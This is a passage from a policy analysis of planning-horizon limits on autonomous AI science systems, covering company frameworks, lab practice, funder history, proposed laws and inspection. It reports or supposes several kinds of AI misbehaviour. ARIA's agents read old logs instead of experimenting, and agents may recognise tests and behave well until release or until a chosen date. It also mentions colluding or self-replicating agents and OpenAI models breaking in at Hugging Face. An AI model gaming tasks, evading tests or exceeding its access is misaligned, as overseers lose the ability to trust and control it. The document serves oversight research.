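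OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends what to require, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

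OpenAI's April 2025 version of the framework also has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so the wording may change.

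Such an exception would let a company loosen a horizon limit considerably. Suppose a company capped its science system at 10 steps and a rival went to 50. The company could then raise its cap to 49 steps and still be more protective than the rival, though little of the original limit would remain. If every company had the same exception, none could use it to raise its limit first, and the limits might hold. But a single company without a limit could lead all the others to raise theirs.

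The exception would also be hard to apply to research inside a company. It depends on a rival releasing a system, and a company can use an autonomous science system for years without releasing it. A company that followed the rule strictly would then have to keep its own limit even if it suspected that its rival had none, but a company with strong suspicions might rewrite the rule.

The law might prevent some of this, but only where it requires the safeguard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act, while its separate Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. A voluntary horizon limit would be one of those practices, and the company that adopted it could drop it.

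OpenAI has looked to other companies to join it when considering larger sacrifices. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that it might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui thought a pause would be hard to agree on. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for pacing the most advanced AI through "collective action among frontier labs" together with government measures that change companies' incentives. Competition law may restrict what rivals can agree among themselves. OpenAI's conduct fits the game theory fairly well. It has accepted losses of a few weeks, or of about a fifth of the computing power it monitors, on its own, but wants other companies to join it in anything that would slow development much more.

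### How much work a limit would now slow

How much a horizon limit holds a company back also depends on how much research the company has already handed over to AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't measure how far ahead Claude planned or how much of the work needed a long horizon.

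Suppose a horizon limit doubled the time taken by all the work that Claude led, and that the company's tasks ran one after another. The limit would have added less than 1 per cent to the total time in February, but 26 per cent by August. The true figure could be far lower, because research tasks don't all run one after another and much of Claude's work might need only short plans. Even so, a company loses almost nothing by adopting a limit before it depends on long-running systems, but may have to reorganise a quarter of its research if it waits six months.

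*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People with direct knowledge of the models said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

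Anonymous sources who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, so the article can't show how common these views are. But staff have some influence. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, and a company can't easily replace people who know how to build such systems. If enough of them insisted on a horizon limit, dropping it could hurt the company more than a slower research programme would.

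Anthropic replied to Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security. This was also a delay, but the company chose it before release.

Both companies are also debating whether to keep their most advanced future models for internal use. Doing so would reduce the pressure from customers who want systems that can work for longer, but not the pressure from the companies' own research, which has the most to gain from long plans. It would also make it harder for outsiders to see whether any limit was in force. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

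Some insiders would let outsiders use these models only through products for particular fields, including science and mathematics. A university laboratory that bought one might have little say over the product's planning horizon, because the AI company would already have set it.

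## How laboratories and research funders have treated limits on experiments

Most autonomous science systems in use in 2025 and 2026 choose one experiment or batch at a time and examine the results before choosing the next, so a planning-horizon limit would have little effect on many of them today. But their developers seem to work this way because it suits the tools and because people still want to check the results, so this practice is weak evidence that laboratories would keep a limit once it slowed them down. Funders have a longer record, having attached safety conditions to money for biology research since the 1970s.

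### How current systems choose experiments

Kosmos, a system from the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, analyses data that scientists have already collected. Given a dataset and a goal, it works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Kosmos*. In each cycle, the system runs up to ten literature searches and analyses, adds the results to a shared store of findings, and uses that store to propose tasks for the next cycle. An average run includes about 200 of these tasks, and nobody can intervene until the run ends.

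Kosmos appears to plan only one cycle at a time, so a cap on look-ahead would change little, but a cap on running time could matter more. Academic groups working with the developers estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them about six months, roughly double their estimate for five cycles. By that measure, ending the run after five cycles would lose about half the value. If a person instead spent an hour reviewing the results after every five cycles and then let the system continue, a 12-hour run would take 15 hours, a negligible delay compared with six months.

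The benefits of the review might even outweigh the time and effort it takes. Only 58 per cent of the statements in which Kosmos interpreted its results were accurate, and Mitchener and colleagues list the inability to steer it during a run as a limitation they expect to fix. More cycles don't always help. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but the team preferred the more coherent account Kosmos had produced after eight.

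Google's Co-Scientist runs no experiments. Its agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, who describe the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), designed it for a scientist who sets the goal and can add or correct ideas along the way. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that experts also chose which of its ideas to test in the laboratory.

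Limiting Co-Scientist's computing time might affect it, though limiting the number of experiments it could plan ahead would barely do so. This is because the ratings of its ideas rose as it used more computing, with no sign of levelling off across 203 research goals. But Co-Scientist rated the ideas itself, in a tournament, so the ratings don't show that laboratories would confirm more of the later ideas.

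The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has built a test system called Albert. According to ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), one agent proposes several hypotheses and experiments to test them, a second picks the most useful hypothesis to test next, and a third runs the experiment. The loop can run for 24 hours, and ARIA does not describe any step where a person approves an experiment. The instruments are simulated, so a badly chosen experiment would not harm anyone.

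In one ARIA test relevant to constructive experiments, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, and every experiment reduced its score. Some versions could write their own software tools, while others could only use the instruments provided. After 50 runs of each version, ARIA found that the extra abilities brought surprisingly little automatic benefit, and some runs got stuck debugging their own programs. This fits the theory that a short planning horizon does the most harm when useful measurements aren't available from the start, since in this test they were.

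ARIA did restrict Albert in one way. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of discovering the rules by experiment, so ARIA isolated the runs and limited their memory. The limits took away nothing ARIA valued, because it had no use for a score based on old answers.

Laboratories with real instruments also tend to choose one step at a time. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, call Bayesian optimisation the most widely used way to find the most informative next experiment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the choice as

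$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y}\,U(y,a)+\eta\,I(\omega;Y_a\mid D_t)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Cost}(a)-\kappa\,\mathrm{Risk}(a)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected usefulness of the result y of experiment a. The second is the information the experiment is expected to give about the unknown ω, given the data so far, and the last two subtract its cost and its risk. The weights η, λ and κ set how much each counts. Every term concerns only the next experiment, so this is one-step selection with a risk penalty. A laboratory that raised κ would avoid individually dangerous experiments, but the formula would still allow a series of individually safe steps that together led to harm.

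At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix, bake and scan powders through the night. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments, but people set the direction and decide what to test next. The laboratory works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When something jams, a graduate student gets a message and tries to fix it remotely.

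The A-Lab works quickly, but its results still need checking. In 2023 its team reported making dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. In January 2026 the team issued a correction that, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), revised claims about both the novelty and the synthesis of the materials.

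Other robotic laboratories leave different decisions to people. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes an AI system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that picks questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes, while scientists define the priorities and oversee the ethics. Google's prototype for molecular biology requires closer supervision. Researchers still review the sequences it designs, check its protocols and watch the robot, according to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026).

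Google's system also shows how a short loop makes it possible to correct errors early. While searching for molecules that bind the protein myoglobin, the system seemed to have found a better candidate, but a control test showed that the molecule didn't really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. A long plan based on the first result would have been built on an error.

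Some systems have gone further with less supervision. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a mobile robotic chemist that, as early as 2020, ran a campaign for many days with negligible human intervention. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) recounts how researchers more recently connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a laboratory that runs experiments remotely, and the model improved a method for making proteins over six rounds. But a long campaign doesn't have to be planned far ahead, and each round still depended on the results of the one before.

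Much of the benefit of robotic laboratories probably doesn't depend on long plans. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and found that these laboratories typically reached a given goal with about a sixth of the experiments needed by a reference strategy. Bayesian optimisation usually looks one step ahead, so a laboratory with a one-step cap could keep much of this gain. However, the review didn't compare long and short horizons, and the gains varied widely.

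Laboratories also seem likely to want longer horizons. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argues that AI for biomedicine must reason over days to months because test results are slow, costly and only partly informative. In Zitnik's proposal, scientists still choose which experiments to pursue. This would keep human approval but give up a short horizon, so the safety benefit would depend on how well people could judge each experiment.

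Until recently, limits on how long AI agents could run mattered less because the models were weak. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers, and three attempts failed. During long tasks the agents lost track of earlier decisions, and when a training run took too long they often replaced the planned method with a simpler one. A developer would have given up almost nothing by limiting how long those agents ran. But the agents used models from 2025, and OpenAI has since built a model to work alone for very long periods, so a developer would now give up much more by setting such a limit.

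### Whether slow testing makes a limit easier to accept

Scientists who use AI increasingly have more ideas than they can test. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The respondents came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

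The survey covered scientists' general use of AI and did not test horizon limits. A growing backlog could also mean that AI is producing more poor ideas. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that the team hadn't studied the quality of the hypotheses, but that he suspected many were worth considering.

Most scientists wouldn't notice a limit on AI-run experiments, because they don't use AI to run experiments. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages.

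Faster planning may not help much if testing is the bottleneck. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe physical verification as slow and partial, and point out that scientists must interpret the results before they count as evidence. Estimating a new material's stability by computer takes hours, while trying to make it can take months. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) adds that robots can't make cells grow faster. On this reading, if a laboratory waits three months for a result, having someone spend a day reviewing the next plan adds little delay.

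The same shortage can also be an argument for longer planning horizons, because choosing tests well matters more when a laboratory can run only a few. Gary Peltz, a Stanford scientist looking for drugs to treat liver scarring, tested two drugs he had chosen himself and three suggested by Co-Scientist. Neither of his own choices helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring in assays with live human cells. Five drugs are too few to show whether Peltz or Co-Scientist chooses better, and Co-Scientist was picking individual drugs rather than planning a series of tests. Still, the example shows how much a laboratory can waste on the wrong tests, and a system that plans further ahead might waste less.

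Both arguments can be right, as a hypothetical project shows. Suppose people need 10 days to plan 30 tests, while an AI system plans them almost instantly. Suppose also that looking further ahead cuts the number of tests from 30 to 24, a reduction within the range of the simulations.

| | Each test takes 3 days | Each test takes 0.1 days |
|---|---|---|
| People plan, 30 tests | 100 days | 13 days |
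| System plans one step ahead, 30 tests | 90 days | 3 days |
| System plans further ahead, 24 tests | 72 days | 2.4 days |

When tests are slow, a project planned by people takes only 11 per cent longer than one in which the system plans one step ahead. When tests are fast, it takes more than four times as long. Limits that require people to review or plan the work are therefore easier to accept when testing is slow. A cap on how far ahead the system can plan makes the project a quarter longer whether tests are slow or fast, so slow testing does not make that limit easier to accept.

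The first column also suggests a compromise. If people could find the 24-test plan themselves, the project would take 82 days instead of the one-step system's 90. The laboratory would still be 10 days behind a rival whose AI system planned ahead, but many laboratories could probably accept that delay.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up fields more if they can easily remove their testing bottlenecks. Mathematics and computer science can check many results automatically, so required human review would slow them most. Review would slow biology and materials science less until robots make testing much faster. Hall quotes Stanford data scientist James Zou as saying that robotic laboratories are still limited mostly to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

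Some proposed improvements would also make limits harder to accept. Bisht and colleagues recommend that AI systems keep a lasting record of their beliefs and changing goals throughout an investigation. That might make the systems better scientists, but it would give them much more of what a horizon limit is meant to withhold.

### What funders pay for

Public funders mostly want AI to make science faster. ARIA writes of the potential for "massive acceleration in knowledge discovery". In early 2026 it chose twelve projects to build AI scientists and gave each about £500,000 for nine months. A team with nine months to produce a new finding has good reason to let its system run unattended. ARIA also created Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop ways of guaranteeing that AI systems behave safely.

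The US government's Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific breakthroughs, according to *Charting a Course for AI in Science* in Issues in Science and Technology. The presidential order that began it in November 2025 required the Department of Energy to build a platform where AI agents could test hypotheses and automate research, and to review its laboratories' ability to run experiments directed by AI. The order sets security rules, such as who may use the platform and its data, but it doesn't limit how many steps ahead an agent may plan.

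Google DeepMind advises funders to pay for automated laboratories and notes that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them. It also recommends letting researchers choose their own AI tools without "excessive approvals". Google DeepMind makes such tools, so it has an interest in this advice. Its four urgent priorities for funders and policymakers are access to agents, usable data, more testing capacity and better peer review, and they don't include a limit on autonomy.

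No funder is publicly known to have made a grant conditional on a limit to the planning horizon or to the number of unreviewed experiments. Public funders in Sweden and Britain supported the Chalmers project. Its scientists stress the need for human oversight, but Wik presents this as their own view and mentions no grant condition.

A funder, unlike a single laboratory, could require the same limit of everyone it pays, so none of its grantees would fall behind the others by complying. It could also pay for extra tests, which in the invented project with slow tests would mean 18 more days of laboratory time. But the condition wouldn't bind a company using its own money, and a grantee competing with one could still lose a patent by keeping the limit.

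Periodic Labs, an American start-up that builds robotic laboratories for AI, raised $300 million in its first funding round in 2025. Its investors profit if it discovers something valuable before anyone else does. They could also demand safety limits, since an accident might destroy the company, but most of the harm from a system that escaped control would fall on other people.

LawZero, the nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors who wanted safer AI, so it has less reason than a company to drop a safeguard when a competitor is faster. Periodic raised about ten times as much in its first funding round. A careful nonprofit can show that a limited system works, but it probably can't outspend the companies that reject the limit.

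The rewards for individual scientists mostly favour speed as well. According to Issues in Science and Technology, narrow measures of productivity and the pressure to publish make AI tools attractive, whatever their effect on the quality of research. A grant condition that set a limit would work against these rewards, because a scientist who kept to the limit and published after a rival might have trouble getting the next grant, even from the funder that imposed it.

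### When funders in biology imposed limits

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria could acquire new resistance to antibiotics or carry genes from tumour viruses. Scientists around the world appear to have complied. The voluntary pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under suitable containment.

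The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. In their later form, the guidelines cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that takes NIH money for such research, including projects with other funding, which made it hard for a university to avoid them by moving a risky experiment onto a private grant. Companies without federal money did not have to follow the guidelines, although many did, and bills in Congress to cover everyone failed.

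In 1977, during the race to make insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. The scientists said they destroyed the copies when they learned of the problem, then repeated the work with approved material. The rule delayed them, but they still published their discovery that year.

Work on the human insulin gene required much stricter containment. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a high-security laboratory in England to do this work, but found that its samples were contaminated with the rat gene. Meanwhile, the start-up Genentech and its partners at a California hospital built the human gene from chemicals, a method exempt from the strict containment rules, and announced that bacteria had made human insulin. Their method might have won anyway, but the rules clearly slowed the Harvard team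 more than Genentech and its partners.

NIH could also punish researchers by cutting their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave an experimental gene treatment to two patients, one in Italy and one in Israel, without his university's approval. He lost federal grants as a result. He had been able to do the experiment abroad, but he still needed American money for the rest of his research.

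NIH kept the guidelines but relaxed them repeatedly from 1978 onwards, as experience and further experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. By the early 1980s, most ordinary work faced few restrictions. Scientists had accepted the early limits partly because NIH could loosen them in response to evidence. A planning-horizon limit would be harder to loosen on that basis, since years without an accident could mean either that long plans were safe or that the limit was working.

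Flu researchers organised their own pause in 2012. Two teams, in the Netherlands and in Wisconsin, had used NIH money to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. That January, 39 leading flu scientists, including members of both teams, agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments considered the risks, and they later extended the pause to about a year. The signatories included most of the laboratories able to do the work, so a scientist who stopped had little reason to fear being overtaken. Laboratories that hadn't signed were free to continue, and the pause didn't cover other viruses.

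Both teams had finished their main experiments before the pause and published them during it. They gave up follow-up studies, but they already had the credit for being first. The scientists ended the pause in January 2013, saying that governments had had time to review the issue. Those with American funding had to wait until the US government finished its new rules for approving grants.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later granted exceptions to 10 of them. The government asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily and had no power over work abroad that it didn't fund. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for grants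 of this kind. Scientists whose funding stopped had little choice about complying unless they obtained an exception, and laboratories would probably seek similar exceptions from a limit on the planning horizons of autonomous science systems.

One NIH grant from this period had a condition similar to a cap on unreviewed experiments. The grant went to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that paid for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. If an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, EcoHealth had to stop and tell NIH. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. The relevant progress report had arrived about two years late. EcoHealth disputed NIH's claim, saying it had reported the data earlier. In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

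The condition was clear, and anyone with the data could have checked it. But NIH depended on the grantee to report the result, and the penalty came years later. A funder would find it harder to enforce a limit on a system's planning horizon, because training can lengthen the horizon without any visible change.

Policy has changed several times since. In May 2024 the White House issued broader rules for dangerous research, due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before they took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them within 120 days and to pause federal funding for such research in the meantime. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, but the September deadline passed without a replacement policy. The order also asked for a plan to cover research without federal funding, which grant conditions could not reach. Such changes complicate a laboratory's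 decision about whether to accept a slower method, because a competitor may expect the rule to disappear before the project is finished.

The first gene-edited babies were born in 2018, after a scientist who didn't depend on a funder's approval ignored limits that most others followed. In 2015, an international meeting of scientists had said that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also prohibited it. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, still edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born. Chinese investigators found that he had raised the money himself, forged an ethics approval and avoided supervision.

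Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies, and some urged him not to go ahead, but none stopped him. A Chinese court said he had acted for fame and profit and sent him to prison for three years. One scientist was enough to break a restriction that nearly everyone else respected. The punishment may deter others, but it came only after the children had been born.

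In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues to stop working toward mirror bacteria, cells whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. Nobody could make such cells yet, but the group warned that they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. It asked funders to make clear that they wouldn't support the work. Kate Adamala, a signatory who had been trying to build a mirror cell, had already dropped her project.

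The request is not binding, and it leaves scientists free to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. People have followed it so far, but it has hardly been tested, because the scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Nobody had to give up a nearly finished result, and no company had built its business on the work. In fields where AI systems choose one batch of experiments at a time, funders could still ask for a horizon limit while laboratories have similarly little to lose. Laboratories will have more to lose as they come to depend on longer plans.

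## Laws and proposals that would mandate a limit

Unlike a grant condition, a law can bind a company that spends its own money. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, California or New York limits how far ahead an AI system may plan. Researchers have proposed two rules that would come close to such a limit. One would ban the most capable systems that plan over long periods, and the other would cap the number of actions a system may take before a person steps in.

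### A ban on capable long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes a law forbidding developers to build long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability. The paper defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. Governments would strictly control the resources needed to build these agents. The paper also calls for mandatory reporting to help regulators stop unlawful projects.

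Their reason is that tests may not reveal the danger. To find out whether an agent would escape control, testers have to give it a chance to escape, and it might succeed. If they only pretend to, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well until its release. Cohen told Kraus in a 2024 podcast interview that such tricks would work until an agent recognised the test, and that years of papers showing success with weaker agents would then be irrelevant. So a developer can't answer the argument by showing that its system has passed every safety test.

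The proposal doesn't give a number for "sufficiently capable". It treats a system as dangerously capable if its developers trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators list those abilities, estimate the computing power needed to produce them, and use that estimate as the threshold, an approach he called crude. He first mentioned 10 to the power of twenty-something arithmetic operations, then said the right exponent might be thirty-something.

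Above the threshold, the ban would act as a mandatory horizon limit, because a laboratory could comply by shortening its system's planning horizon. Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, reasoning that they would do only what people do. Few current systems would qualify for this exemption. In 2024, Cohen already counted chatbots trained on human ratings as weak reinforcement learners, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning.

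A laboratory would also need to know what counts as a long period. Twenty experiments may take an afternoon in a simulator or three years with mice. If the law set the limit in months, a software company could plan hundreds of steps ahead, while a biology laboratory could barely plan two.

Cohen accepts that the ban would catch some harmless systems, since nobody can yet tell which long-term planners would take an opportunity to escape. He would relax the ban as research made it easier to tell them apart, but thinks it would be too dangerous to wait for that research before imposing it. The word "designed" may also make the ban too narrow. A language model may pick up long-term aims from its training text although nobody designed it to have them, and its developer could truthfully deny having built a long-term planning agent.

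Kraus and Cohen were discussing Cohen's design for an agent in a closed room when Kraus remarked that, without outside intervention, business pressure would favour AI without this kind of constraint. Cohen said developers could build the agent, but admitted it would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy.

### A cap on unsupervised actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that a threshold for training compute misses agents that do much of their reasoning while they run. Counting the computation an agent uses while running wouldn't be enough either, because several people may run the same agent in parallel, one run may reuse what another stored, and an agent that keeps learning can learn to do with almost no computation what once took a long search.

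Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human oversight. Developers would exclude inherently dangerous actions from those an agent can take, so that each remaining action was normally safe by itself and the risk came from long sequences. An agent could take T actions in a row once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. After T actions, it would have to stop or consult a person. Developers would tell the regulator which actions the agent may take, how long an unsupervised sequence may be, how they count its length, and what evidence they have that shorter sequences are safe.

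This rule limits unreviewed work and leaves the planning horizon alone, so it can give the opposite result from the ban:

| Science system | Ban on long-term planners | Cap of 20 unsupervised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses each experiment for its immediate result and runs 10,000 over a weekend | Legal | Illegal |
| Plans 50 experiments ahead, and a person approves each one | Illegal if capable enough | Legal |
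| Plans 50 experiments ahead and runs them all unsupervised | Illegal if capable enough | Illegal |

Osogami expects and intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy. If a regulator started at 10 actions and wanted a month of evidence for each extra one, reaching 100 would take seven and a half years. The regulator could start much higher, since some science systems already complete about 200 tasks in a run without anyone stepping in, but it would then be relying on a safety record that nobody collected for this purpose.

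The step from T − 1 to T is also the weakest part of the argument. As in the camera-blocking experiment, a cheat may appear only at a certain length. If the shortest cheat takes 20 actions, an agent with a perfect record at 19 could still cheat at 20. Osogami also warns that an agent may behave harmlessly until some chosen date, which would undermine any evidence from a trial period. The paper offers the cap as a baseline for further research. It leaves open how to make agents halt reliably, and has no solution for agents that happen to work together without a common controller.

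### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, is whether the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July but kept this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Its *Recital 111* page lists a model's level of autonomy and access to tools among the criteria, and Commission guidance adds that these factors can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

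The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which helps companies comply with the Act, lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" as a possible source of systemic risk, along with the ability to operate autonomously and the level of human oversight. Companies that sign must look for such risks and decide whether they are acceptable before proceeding with a model, according to the text reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). But the code sets no maximum horizon, so a company could find that its model plans a year ahead, judge the risk acceptable and release it. The code is also voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act.

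Many autonomous science systems may fall outside the Act. Article 2(6), which Mishcon de Reya reprints, excludes AI that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that built a system only to discover drugs could claim this exemption, but its claim would be weaker if it instead used a general-purpose chatbot model that it also sells for other purposes. The Act also excludes research and testing before release, and it is debatable how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

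The recital behind the exemption, which the Future of Life Institute also publishes, gives freedom of science as the reason. Legislators might also argue that science systems are safer because they are specialised, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that specialisation is enough. They warn that specialised agents with a drive to preserve themselves could collude or create more capable versions of themselves.

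Developers covered by the systemic-risk rules must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* calls the scope of this duty legally uncertain. OpenAI did tell the office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Quietly lengthening a planning horizon would probably not count as an incident, because nothing has gone wrong at that point. EUbusiness reports that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

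### State laws and the bills in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It doesn't limit planning horizons, but it addresses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of models, so research inside a company isn't generally exempt. A university that builds a science system on someone else's model isn't a developer under this law.

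California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, so a voluntary horizon limit would have some legal force if a developer wrote it into its framework. The developer would then have to keep the limit or publish a revised framework, with reasons, within 30 days. This is a weak commitment, but rivals and customers would at least learn that the limit had been dropped. The legal obligation also gives developers a good reason to leave the limit out of their frameworks.

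New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 excluded universities doing academic research. LawAI points to recent assessments that state laws may be poorly suited to incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

Three major proposals are before Congress, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this power without setting binding federal safety standards for all developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside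 AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three includes a cap on planning horizon among its main provisions. The SAFE AI Act comes closest with its power to limit capability growth, since a regulator might treat longer planning as a capability, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Requiring approval before release would do little about a science system that a company never released, even if the bill did not explicitly exempt research. Evaluators working inside the company could at least see such a system.

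### What an inspector could measure

Some researchers would regulate "agency" more generally. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) suggests a threshold above which the law could keep a system out of sectors such as energy, finance and health care. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal ceilings on agency, comparable to emission standards. However, no instrument measures planning the way a meter measures emissions from a chimney.

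If a science system chooses experiments by formula, an inspector can read the code and see how many steps it simulates. The inspector could also offer the system the same choice twice, once as the last experiment in the budget and once with another to follow. A true one-step selector picks the same experiment both times. In the chemist's problem, a system that looked ahead would calibrate the detector with two runs left but use the crude test with one. A language model might detect the inspection and change its choices to pass.

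The training reward is harder to inspect because it leaves no visible mark on the finished system, so an inspector who arrived after training would depend on the developer's records. With a discount factor of γ per step, the effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. A factor of 0.9 gives about 10 steps and 0.99 gives about 100, so one extra digit in a settings file can make the horizon ten times as long.

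The number of hours a system runs without review is much easier to check. Logs record when the system started and when a person signed off, though not whether that person understood what they were approving. An inspector would also have to count the agents working together, because a cap of 10 actions per agent would let a team of 10,000, the size OpenAI has used on a mathematics problem, take 100,000 actions between reviews. For this reason, Osogami would add up the actions of the whole group.

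Before GPT-5 existed, a blogger suggested that a standard language model could read a system's code and answer fixed questions about how much weight the system gave to events weeks or years away. The blogger gave a 25 per cent chance that models would become good enough at this in time to be useful. Models have improved greatly since then, but a developer with billions at stake would still have a strong incentive to write code that misled the model checking it.

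One legal analysis of AI licensing rules concluded that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A cap on how software selects experiments might therefore be easier to challenge in US courts than a cap on how long a robot laboratory runs unattended.

### Complying in name only

A developer under a 10-step cap could chain short runs. The first run plans ten experiments and leaves notes on what to build next, and the second continues from those notes. After five runs the laboratory has carried out a 50-step programme, although no run planned more than ten steps.

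The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a rule for measuring computing power that would catch this if applied to experiments. The rule counts every earlier computation that could have changed an output, so an inspector using it on experiments would treat the five runs as one. But nearly every experiment in a laboratory depends on earlier ones, so a strict count would cover the laboratory's whole history. The law could instead let results pass between runs and forbid passing plans, but some notes are partly both, such as one saying that the detector needs calibrating before anyone can trust it.

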